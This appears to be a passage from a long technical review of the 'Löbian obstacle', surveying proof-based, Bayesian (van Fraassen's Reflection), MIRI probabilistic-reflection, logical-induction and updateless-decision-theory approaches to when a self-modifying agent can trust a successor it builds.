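These engineers had already posed the logical part of the successor problem by asking when a system may replace part of itself on the strength of its own proof. Artemov's 1998 report showed that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such replacements. But a prover's replacement is easier to justify than an agent's, because a prover outputs only theorems. A new checker is good enough if the old rules could have proved the same theorems, and one can often show this without assuming that the old rules are sound. An agent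 must also show that its successor's actions will achieve the goal. Knowing that the successor accepts only what T proves does not help with this unless whatever T proves is true.

Milawa in effect follows the split rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered, with one test for internal changes and another for everything else. The rule suits a prover but not an agent, because a prover never has to build a second machine or protect anything in the outside world. LCF's solution, a fixed kernel, does not carry over to agents either. The kernel makes it safe to change how a prover searches, since a bad search can at worst fail to find a theorem. In a Gödel machine with inconsistent axioms, however, a faster search may lead to a disastrous rewrite sooner.

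### Proving a prover correct, and the assumption it takes

More recently, researchers have used proof assistants to verify provers, including the proof assistants themselves. Much of this work concerns HOL, a family of provers for higher-order logic, which allows general statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) builds on Harrison's partial verification of the prover HOL Light and on a verified HOL implementation by Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and colleagues.

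Gödel's theorem means that these proofs need either a stronger assumption or a weaker target:

- In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom stating that a very large set exists.
- The soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues assumes a universe of sets big enough to interpret all of HOL.
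- A team that verified a type checker for the proof assistant Coq inside Coq took it as an axiom that calculations in Coq's logic always end. This implies that the logic is consistent, so Coq cannot prove it.

Such a proof is still useful in practice because it can reveal mistakes in a prover's code, which are far more likely than a contradiction in higher-order logic. But in each case the verifying theory is stronger than the one it verifies, just as a parent in the 2013 draft's hierarchy is stronger than its successor.

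Fallenstein and Kumar applied these tools to the successor problem in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). They implemented a procedure in the prover HOL4 that takes a sentence φ and produces the theorem "if φ is provable, then φ". The theorem assumes that a large cardinal exists, which provides a model of HOL inside HOL, and whatever HOL proves is true in this model. The procedure then has to show, for each φ, that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. A parent that makes this assumption can therefore trust a successor that reasons in plain HOL, but not one that makes the same assumption.

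Fallenstein and Kumar allowed longer chains by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and adapting an idea called model polymorphism. As in Fallenstein's design with κ, an agent must prove that an act is safe for an arbitrary number of further steps, without knowing the number.

In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed Kumar about trying this on a concrete case. The team wanted to prove a theorem in HOL about agents that rewrite themselves over several steps in Botworld, a simulated grid of programmable robots. Kumar called this a "massive undertaking". The team built much of the infrastructure and got a better idea of what the proof and a prototype agent would require.

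## Van Fraassen's Reflection and trust in future opinions

A proof-based agent either has a proof or lacks one, while people mostly act on opinions that come in degrees. Philosophers separately debate whether to trust the opinions one will hold later. This debate goes back to Bas van Fraassen's paper "Belief and the Will" (1984), which proposed a principle called Reflection. The statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same idea a year earlier.

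Let P(A) be a person's present probability for A, and let pₜ(A) be the probability that the same person will give A at a later time t. Van Fraassen's Reflection requires that

P(A | pₜ(A) = r) = r

where the bar means "given that". Suppose that a woman expects tomorrow's forecast to leave her either 80% or 40% confident of rain, and thinks the first has a chance of 1 in 4. By the principle, 100 such evenings should lead to about 25 mornings at 80%, with rain after 20 of them, and 75 mornings at 40%, with rain after 30. That is 50 rainy days in 100, so her probability for rain this evening should be 50%. In general, one's present probability should equal the average of one's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. If she is 70% confident of rain this evening, she violates the principle.

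### Bets that lose whatever happens

Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money in every outcome. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) gives the example of a man who is sure that he can't drive safely after ten drinks, but also sure that after ten drinks he would be certain that he could. The man thinks there is an even chance that he will have ten drinks tonight. A bookie offers him one bet now and, if he gets drunk, a second one later.

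| What happens | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't have ten drinks | −1 | not offered | −1 |
| He has them and can drive safely | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| He has them and can't drive safely | +2 | −3 | −1 |

While sober, he gives the middle row zero probability, so the first bet has an expected value of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1, or ½. Once drunk, he is certain that he can drive, so the second bet looks like a sure gain of 1, but he loses 1 overall in every case.

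*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives a general method for winning money with certainty from someone who violates Reflection. Suppose a person thinks there is a chance d that their later probability for A will be r, and their current probability for A, conditional on that, is n. A bookie can then guarantee a win of d times the gap between r and n, using bets on A with a $1 prize.

Maher replies that the man should turn down the first bet, even though it would be a good bet by itself. The man knows that he will take the second bet if he gets drunk, so he can foresee that accepting the first will lose him 1 whatever happens. David Christensen objected in 1991 that the loss would prove little anyway, since a man whose sober and drunk opinions conflict is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because planning is impossible unless a person's earlier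 and later selves are more consistent with each other than two strangers are.

The Dutch book also depends on the man being right about how his opinions will change. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), if we don't assume that people are infallible, a person can violate the principle without facing a sure loss, as long as they conditionalize. This means that when they learn E, they replace their probability for A with their earlier probability for A given E. A man who did this would still doubt his driving after ten drinks. He would refuse the second bet, contrary to his own prediction, and could make a profit.

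Briggs concludes that the Dutch book reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. Believing both A and not-A is incoherent because they cannot both be true, but someone who believes "I believe both A and not-A" may be coherent and have a low opinion of their own reasoning. To tell the two apart, Briggs holds the person's actual bets fixed and considers how they would turn out in other possible situations. If the man stays sober, he has made only the first bet, which would have paid 2 if he had got drunk and been unable to drive, so his actual bets do not lose in every possible situation. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* reaches a similar verdict with a different test, which counts a person as incoherent only if the bets lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch books for the ordinary laws of probability meet this condition, but the one for van Fraassen's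 Reflection does not.

### Drink, drugs and a forgotten dinner

If the man is certain that he will have ten drinks, the principle requires him to be certain, while still sober, that he will be able to drive safely afterward. Christensen's example is an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. The principle requires a person who knows they are about to take it to be 99% confident of this already.

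William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves forgetting rather than a drug or a mistake. You are eating spaghetti. Later you will have forgotten this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti on one evening in ten, so you will give "I had spaghetti that evening" a probability of 10%. That opinion will be reasonable then, but it would be foolish to adopt it now, while you are eating. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, treats van Fraassen's principle as one about learning and other favourable changes of opinion, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting.

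Maher also shows that the principle can recommend taking a drug and then making a bad bet. A bookie pays $1 for a correct guess about a coin toss and takes $2 for a wrong one, so a sensible person doesn't play. A harmless drug would make the person certain of either heads or tails, with equal chances. If the person applies the principle to the beliefs the drug would cause, they expect their guess to be right, so taking the drug and betting looks like a sure gain of $1. But the guess would be random, with an expected loss of 50 cents.

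### Van Fraassen's later defence

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) replaces his earlier reliance on Dutch books with an argument about a weather forecaster. At 6 p.m. the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, to be updated by 8 a.m. according to a written manual. Someone studies the manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. The evening forecast is clearly defective, and no bet is needed to show it. Van Fraassen concludes that one's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one thinks one may come to have. He calls this principle General Reflection, and it also applies to vague opinions and to estimates of quantities.

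The 1984 formula follows from General Reflection for a person with exact probabilities who will know their own opinions at time t. Consider a bet on A that costs x and pays 1, and that the bookie cancels unless pₜ(A) is exactly x. At time t the person will value this bet at zero in every case, because either the bookie has cancelled it or its price matches their probability. The only value in the range is zero, so they must also value it at zero now. If X stands for "pₜ(A) = x", this gives

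(1 − x) · P(A and X) − x · P(not-A and X) = 0

which simplifies to P(A and X) = x · P(X). Dividing by P(X) gives the original principle.

Van Fraassen answers the counterexamples with a dilemma. Suppose scientists discover that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and one of them, who is not a materialist, learns that he will have this deficiency for the next five years. He should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons and to discount any strange new sympathy for materialism, rather than just predict his own conversion. If he can do this, he has no reason to violate the principle. If the deficiency is too strong for that, what he says in five years will no longer express his own opinions, and the principle won't apply to it. Nor does it apply to what people say in their sleep or repeat because a hypnotist planted it. For forgotten meals, van Fraassen suggests that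 one should later have a definite opinion about how often one ate something but a completely vague one about whether one ate it on any particular day, which General Reflection allows.

Maher had already called the idea that a drunk man is no longer the same person "a desperate move", and the claim that he has no opinions about his driving is no more natural. The defence also makes the principle of little use in difficult cases. Before applying it, a person must decide whether a future state of mind will contain genuine opinions under their own control, which is most of what they need to know to decide whether to trust that state of mind.

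### When the principle does hold

Briggs instead restricts the principle to cases where you are certain that you will conditionalize and certain that the evidence you conditionalize on will be true. Assume also that you will learn exactly one of a list of possible bodies of evidence. If your later probability for A is r, you must then have learned some B for which your present P(A | B) is r. Averaging over every such B gives r again, so the principle follows from the laws of probability. Drink and LSQ violate the first condition or the second, and forgetting violates the first. You must be certain that you will conditionalize, even if you in fact will, because the principle concerns what you expect. Briggs credits Jonathan Weisberg with pointing out that van Fraassen's derivation from conditionalization confuses actually conditionalizing with being certain that you will.

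Few people can be certain of either condition, so Briggs adds a version with a correction term:

P(A | pₜ(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ is the amount by which you expect r to exceed the probability that your evidence will support. In an example adapted from Maher, a magician named Persi tells you how a coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and otherwise he guesses, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain he is right. If he reports heads, the probability that he is right is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. D₁ is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and your credence in heads now, conditional on later being certain of heads, should be 0.95.

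The corrected formula holds for anyone whose probabilities are coherent, including someone who expects to take LSQ. If you think the drug's effect has nothing to do with whether you can fly, D accounts for the whole difference and your current opinion does not change. The formula helps you calculate how far to trust a future opinion when you understand its likely errors, but it cannot show that a future opinion deserves trust.

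Maher proposes that satisfying the principle for a change of opinion is the same as regarding that change as learning. *Superconditioning* (2024) gives a related mathematical result. A change from present probabilities to a set of possible later ones can be represented as conditionalizing if and only if a general form of the principle connects them. The person need not actually have conditionalized on anything.

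### Experts who are unsure of themselves

If we replace the future self with an expert, the principle rules out any expert who is uncertain what their own probabilities are. The principle requires that, given that the expert's probabilities are p, your probabilities are also p. Under that condition, you must give probability 1 to the statement "the expert's probabilities are p", so p must give it probability 1 too.

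*Deference Done Better* (Kevin Dorst and co-authors, 2021) studies experts who lack this certainty. Suppose you know that an underconfident forecaster always gives 90% to whatever weather is actually coming. If you hear that the forecaster is 90% confident of rain, you should be certain of rain, but under the original principle you would be only 90% confident. A common repair is to match what the expert would think after learning what their own opinions are. That works here, because the forecaster would also become certain of rain. But a forecaster who always gives 90% to the wrong weather would also work out the truth from their own forecast. The repair therefore counts you as deferring to someone whose forecasts you know to be backwards.

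Dorst and co-authors propose a condition of intermediate strength: given that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some threshold, your own estimate should be at least that threshold too. You can satisfy this for the underconfident forecaster if your own probability for rain is between 10% and 90%, but you can't satisfy it for the backwards one. They prove that the condition holds exactly when you would rather have any decision made on the expert's opinions than on your own, which is close to what a parent agent needs to think of its successor. The condition also suits successors that are unsure of their own opinions. A successor whose certainties are the theorems of a consistent theory containing PA can't be certain that it is uncertain about a sentence, because such a theory never proves that any given sentence is unprovable in it.

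### The successor in place of the future self

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft contains a tentative schema, equation 7.22, for an agent that trusts its successor's probabilities. Write P for the parent's probabilities and Q for the successor's. Apart from notation, the schema is

P(φ and Q(φ) = p) = p · P(Q(φ) = p)

If P(Q(φ) = p) is not zero, one can divide both sides by it. The left side then becomes a conditional probability, and the result is

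P(φ | Q(φ) = p) = p

This is van Fraassen's Reflection with the successor in place of the future self. The draft does not cite van Fraassen, though even the undivided form appears in his 1995 paper, where he uses it as a step in deriving Reflection from General Reflection.

The schema would serve as the soundness premise that A1 lacked. Suppose the successor performs an act only if it is at least 99% confident that the act leads to G. Then the parent can be at least 99% confident that the successor's act will lead to G, even without knowing which act it will be. Strictly, this needs the version of the schema that Maher uses, which conditions on all of the successor's probabilities at once. Otherwise the successor might tend to choose the acts it is overconfident about.

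Van Fraassen's appeal to integrity doesn't carry over so easily to a successor, because a person can resolve to manage their own opinions well but can't resolve this for somebody else. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for purposes of rationality, a person's relation to their later self is not importantly different from their relation to another person. On that view, replacing the later self with a successor changes nothing important, but Hedden's thesis also conflicts with van Fraassen's Reflection, so it gives the parent no reason to adopt the schema. Briggs's conditions are more useful because a parent can read its successor's code. If it can verify that the successor starts from P and conditionalizes on true evidence, the schema follows for the same reason as it does for one person.

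### Two senses of "reflection"

Both kinds of reflection go from a reasoner's endorsement of a statement to the statement itself. They are most alike when r is 1. Someone who satisfies van Fraassen's Reflection is certain, for each A, that if they will be certain of A, then A is true. This conditional has the same form as the soundness schema □φ → φ. Van Fraassen's principle also covers lower probabilities, including zero, whereas the soundness schema has no consequences for sentences the theory does not prove.

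Löb's theorem doesn't rule out van Fraassen's Reflection, even when every requirement of Löb's proof but one is met. Suppose a person meets Briggs's conditions and will know their own opinions tomorrow, and let Sφ mean "I will be certain of φ tomorrow". All three derivability conditions hold for S, because the person will keep every present certainty, will be certain of whatever follows from their certainties, and will know what they are certain of. They are also certain of Sφ → φ for every φ. The missing requirement is the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence L equivalent to "if SL, then φ". In the philosophers' models, a proposition is a set of possible situations, fixed in advance, and nothing guarantees that any of these sets will behave like L. Van Fraassen adopts such a fixed set of propositions partly to guard against semantic paradoxes, which he says threaten the principle if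 it is applied without restriction.

A parent that reasons about its successor's source code can't avoid such sentences, because any language that can describe programs in general can also express arithmetic. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the successor gives D a probability below ½". Given that the successor gives D 30%, D is true and the parent should give D 100%, while given that the successor gives D 70%, D is false and the parent should give D 0%. The schema therefore fails for D at every value to which the parent gives a positive probability. Anyone who designs a system that assigns probabilities to its own beliefs has to deal with similar sentences.

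Critics of van Fraassen's Reflection object that, as a norm, it requires people to trust future opinions that don't deserve trust, such as those they will form while drunk. A sound theory's soundness schema expresses trust that is deserved, because every instance is true, but Löb's theorem implies that the theory can't prove all of those instances.

The proof that a conditionalizer satisfies van Fraassen's Reflection also does not cover the situation that led Yudkowsky and Herreshoff to the problem. The standard laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. In the two-register example, a parent that obeyed those laws would already be certain that 2 and 6 are the right numbers, but A1 left that calculation to A0.

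## Self-trust for agents that reason with probabilities

A parent that uses probabilities to decide whether to trust a successor must be able to assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities and to the results of calculations it has not yet done. Researchers at MIRI worked on the first requirement in 2013 and on the second in 2016.

### A probability function that describes itself

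MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a draft by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The draft starts from Tarski's theorem that an expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. One common response is to define truth only in a richer language. Another is to treat some sentences as neither true nor false, but then many ordinary sentences can also lose their truth values, and the language cannot identify them. Christiano and his co-authors instead assign probabilities to sentences.

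Let P be a function that gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. It must be coherent: the theorems of some base theory get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ). The language also has a symbol, written Pr here, that is meant to name P. The reflection scheme states that for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1

So if P(φ) is 0.72, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(φ) lies between 0.71 and 0.73, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.7199 and 0.7201. But P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(φ) is exactly 0.72. Conversely, it follows that if P assigns any positive probability to a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b, then P(φ) is in that range.

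Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates the scheme with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it W.

1. Suppose P(W) is below 0.3. By the scheme, P is certain that Pr(W) is below 0.3. That is what W states, so P(W) is 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(W) is above 0.3. Then P is certain that W is false, so P(W) is 0, another contradiction.
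3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

If P also had to be certain that Pr(W) is exactly 0.3, it would be certain that W is false, and no probability for W would work. Open intervals never require that certainty. P is certain that Pr(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and it gives a 30% chance to a value just under 0.3. Someone outside the system can see that W is false, because 0.3 is not less than 0.3, but P still gives W a probability of 0.3.

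The scheme avoids Tarski's theorem in the same way. Tarski's argument requires a predicate that matches the truth exactly, so that a sentence denying its own truth produces a contradiction. P's description of itself can be arbitrarily precise, but it is never exact at the point where the contradiction would arise.

The open intervals also help to prove that a suitable P exists. Each candidate P has a set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every correct open-interval statement about P. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives a P that belongs to its own set, as long as the sets change with P in a sufficiently continuous way. The open intervals ensure this, because if P(φ) is strictly between a and b, so is any value close enough to it. However, the proof gives no way to compute P. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until somebody had a computable version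 and worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

### Why Löb's theorem no longer applies

In his April 2013 post *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A comment on the post adds that any P that obeys the scheme must violate a probabilistic version of the theorem.

Let □φ now mean that Pr(φ) = 1, so that it expresses certainty instead of provability. P is then certain of every instance of □φ → φ, the soundness schema for its own certainty. If P(φ) is 1, P is certain of □φ → φ because it is certain of the consequent. If P(φ) is less than 1, the scheme makes P certain that Pr(φ) is less than 1, so P is certain that □φ is false and therefore that □φ → φ is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved every instance of the soundness schema for its own provability would prove everything, but P is coherent.

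Two differences between P and proof make this possible. A consistent theory containing PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable in it, but whenever P(φ) is below 1, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(φ) is below 1. P also lacks necessitation. When P(φ) is 1, P assigns probability 1 to Pr(φ) being above any given number below 1, such as 0.999, but it may not assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) being exactly 1.

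For any finite list of acts, P is certain of all the corresponding instances at once. A parent that somehow had access to P could therefore carry out step 3 of its argument for a successor that used the same P. But it could not give a general reason for this trust. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, no coherent P that obeys the scheme assigns positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys an internal version of the scheme.

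An agent can also obey the scheme and choose badly, as a comment on Yudkowsky's post shows. Let G be equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it seems to be worth 9. Option B pays 5. If the agent always chooses B, then choosing A has probability zero under P, and the scheme hardly limits what the agent may believe about G conditional on choosing A. The agent may believe that G would probably be true if it chose A, in which case A looks worth less than 5 and the agent chooses B.

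### The button is still not pressed

The scheme also allows agents to put off pressing the button forever. Fallenstein and Soares write that this procrastination paradox affects Christiano's system "in almost the same form" as it affects proof-based systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a technical report by Fallenstein called *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*.

The scheme yields a version of the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent in an endless series presses the button only if P assigns a probability below 1 to a later agent pressing it. Let Bₙ be the sentence "some agent after the nth presses the button".

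1. Suppose P(Bₙ) is less than 1. Since Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, P(Bₙ₊₁) is less than 1 too.
2. By the scheme, P is certain that Pr(Bₙ₊₁) is less than 1, and so certain that agent n+1 presses the button.
3. Then P is certain of Bₙ, which contradicts the supposition.

So P(Bₙ) is 1 for every n. Each agent is certain that a later one will press the button, and none of them does. P can be coherent even though this belief is false, because coherence never requires it to assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(Bₙ) is exactly 1. This leaves open the possibility that some later agent will find a value just under 1 and press the button.

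*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same failure in a related system. A reflective oracle answers questions about the likely outputs of randomized programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The post reports Fallenstein's suggestion to consider only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference. An agent that discounts later rewards has such a goal, so it would lose something by waiting forever.

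A reader of the post doubted that a failure in an infinite series of agents matters in practice. One reply was that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. On this view, a formal system that does not yield this conclusion fails to capture how people reason about infinite cases, which is a reason to be less confident in it elsewhere.

### Trusting later beliefs in logical induction

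Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016 to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet had time to settle. A logical inductor works like a market. On each day n, it sets a price Pₙ(φ) for a contract that pays 1 if φ is true, and this price is its probability for φ. A separate process gradually lists theorems. The main requirement is that no polynomial-time trading strategy makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

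*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) compares logical induction with the usual Dutch book arguments. A bookie who has done more mathematics than you can always take your money, so it would be unreasonable to require that nobody can, and a logical inductor only has to be hard to exploit.

The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor believes today about what it will believe later. It uses:

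- a rule f that picks a later day f(n) for each day n and is not too slow to compute;
- a sequence of sentences φₙ that a computer can generate efficiently;
- a sequence of thresholds pₙ, which may depend on the market's prices;
- a sequence of positive margins δₙ, which a computer can also generate efficiently.

Let Iₙ be 0 if the later price of φₙ is at or below pₙ, and 1 if it is above pₙ by at least δₙ. In between, Iₙ rises evenly from 0 to 1. The theorem is

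Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Iₙ)

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The symbol ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing by Eₙ(Iₙ) gives something close to van Fraassen's Reflection: conditional on later giving φₙ a probability above pₙ, the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ. The gradual rise of Iₙ serves a similar purpose to the open intervals in the 2013 scheme, since a sharp threshold would allow sentences such as "my later probability for this is below ½".

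Unlike the 2013 function, a logical inductor is computable, and it can trust its later beliefs without computing them in advance. But the approximation error matters most for rare events. Suppose the inductor assigns a probability of 1 in 1000 to later becoming confident of φₙ, and the error on that day is also 1 in 1000. The right side of the inequality is then at most 1 in 1000, so after allowing for the error, the theorem guarantees nothing about φₙ. A parent that wants to rule out a rare disaster needs a far smaller error.

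The limit is a more serious problem for an agent that has to act now, because the theorem doesn't give a day by which the error will be small. One could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers and the result would still be a logical inductor, because no trader could make an infinite profit in a million days. If the agent has to decide on day 500 whether to rewrite itself, the theorem gives it no assurance.

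### What an expected-utility agent has to assume

An agent that trusts its later beliefs does not necessarily trust its later actions. Demski and colleagues try to establish trust in later actions for agents that maximize expected utility. They point out that Armstrong did not prove that any such agent tiles. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

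Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before its latest observation. In the standard example, a fair coin is tossed, and a perfect predictor asks you for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying just loses you $10, so an agent that acts on its updated beliefs refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it pays after heads, which a UDT agent does without being rewritten.

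One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. It is easy to show that this agent tiles if utility depends only on what the agent does and not on how it comes to do it. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy without it has the same outward behaviour and is therefore just as good. But this agent settles every later response in advance, which violates the Vingean principle.

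The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time and may not know what its other responses will be, so its choices can be badly coordinated. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, and it would do better to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Assuming that the agent's choices are always well coordinated would rule out such cases, but Demski and colleagues consider this a "bold and unjustifiable" basis for trust.

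Their main theorem uses five assumptions to show that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** Such an action is worth the same as an action that looks identical from outside but changes nothing, given that the agent would make the fixed response anyway. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits.
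- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** Letting its own maximization choose the other response is worth at least as much to the agent as the best particular pair of responses.
- **Action Coordination:** The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** The agent is certain that it will take whichever action maximizes expected utility, though it may not know which action that is.

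The proof compares fixing a response by self-modification with leaving it open. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modifying action is worth the same as some ordinary action combined with the fixed response, which is at most the value of the best pair of ordinary action and response. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well by taking a suitable ordinary action now and letting its maximization choose the response later. The last two assumptions imply that its maximization will choose this response without any modification, so the agent gains nothing by fixing it.

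The argument depends mostly on Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent values committing to a particular chess move at 6. It knows that it will later choose the move with the highest expected value, but it isn't sure what its calculation will return, so it values "whatever I choose" at only 4. It would then rather commit to the move now. To avoid this, it has to know how good its choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

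Faith in Joint Argmax plays a similar role to step 3 of the proof-based parent's argument, because it links the quality of a later choice to the procedure that produced it. Löb's theorem does not rule out this assumption, and an agent that knew all its own expected values would satisfy it. For an agent with limited computing time, however, the theorem that uses this assumption presupposes much of the self-trust we would like it to explain.

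Demski and colleagues hope to replace the assumption with something more realistic based on logical induction. One difficulty is that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which in a logical inductor can be almost anything. They suggest that the agent act on later information unless it has a reason not to. In a variant of the bet above, the coin has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them, and pay as long as the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. They have not yet found a way to make a logical inductor treat its unfinished calculations this way.

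### Learning how good one's choices are

A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by letting the agent underestimate its later choice by up to ε. The rest of the proof does not increase this error, so self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving the response open. In the chess example, ε is 2.

The paper then considers an agent that faces the same kind of choice repeatedly and learns from its rewards. Under certain conditions, its average error goes to zero. Learning from rewards is more realistic than knowing the value of every choice from the start, but the average can go to zero while large errors continue. If an agent makes a serious mistake on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on, the share of mistaken rounds approaches zero, but the agent might still replace itself with something disastrous on one of those rounds.

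The basic version of the result also assumes that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong without this assumption. One action yields 0.9 if the other response is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while a second action yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 in either case. But if choosing the first action means the other response will be bad, and choosing the second means it will be good, the agent gets 0.2 from the first and 0.8 from the second.

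The paper offers two ways to drop the independence assumption. The agent can accept a weaker kind of optimality, or it can be required to explore by trying different responses. Exploration suits choices that can be repeated, but Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't use it to learn about permanent changes to itself, because it never sees all their consequences.

### Estimates that remain open to revision

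Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a kind of reasoning between proof and experiment. A heuristic estimator takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. When it has no information about how two quantities are related, it treats them as independent. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N, and infinitely many altogether.

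Such estimates might avoid limits like Löb's because accepting one is not a permanent commitment. An estimator could give a high probability to "my estimates are usually good" and use this as a reason to believe φ, but still lower its estimate of φ when it finds a better argument. Löb's proof does not allow such exceptions. But this is only a possibility so far. Christiano and colleagues listed six basic properties that a good estimator should have and knew of no estimator that had them all.

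Christiano and colleagues give an example in which such an estimate is badly wrong. The argument about twin primes works equally well for x and x+1, so it gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability should have been below 1 to allow for the chance of overlooking something. Christiano and colleagues also expect some valid arguments to make an estimate worse.

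A proof stays valid when axioms are added, so if a parent has proved that an act leads to G, a successor with the same axioms and more observations can still prove it. But new observations can lower the probability that an act will achieve G. For example, suppose a parent may act only when the act has at least a 90% chance of achieving G. It considers building a successor whose plan is certain to work if a weighted coin lands heads, which happens with 95% probability. If the coin lands tails, the successor's best remaining act has a 40% chance of achieving G.

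If the parent builds a successor that is free to try that act, the chance of G is 97%. But if the successor follows the parent's 90% rule, it has to stop after seeing tails, and the chance is only 95%. The parent would therefore rather build a successor with a different rule, so the 90% rule doesn't tile. Another threshold would not fix this, because unlucky evidence can push the chance of success below any threshold.

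An agent that maximizes expected utility avoids this problem by taking its best available act, even when the odds are poor. But the parent must then trust how the successor gathers and weighs evidence as well as how it reasons. If a faulty camera shows tails when the coin has landed heads, the successor may abandon a plan that was certain to work.

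## The charge that the problem was already known or badly posed

Critics of work on the Löbian obstacle can object that logicians already had the mathematics, that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff failed to credit them, or that the problem will never arise for a real agent. These charges need separate answers, because a problem that logicians already knew about can still matter, and missing citations don't show that a paper contains nothing new.

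### Old mathematics and missing citations

The charge that the mathematics was already known is largely right. The 2013 draft's hierarchy has the same theorems as the first stages of Feferman's progression. By 1985, logicians had published infinite chains of theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. The draft's schema for trusting a successor's probabilities is van Fraassen's Reflection principle applied to that successor.

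The draft's bibliography lists Löb, Tarski, Gentzen, Willard, Weaver and Schmidhuber, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write that they are "not the first" to raise the difficulty. But they do not cite Turing's or Feferman's progressions, or van Fraassen. Knowing the work on progressions would have helped them. For example, they left a claim about Goodstein's theorem to be checked, though a result from 1968 had already settled it. Omitting van Fraassen affects only one tentative equation, but philosophers had by then argued for almost thirty years about when such an equation should hold.

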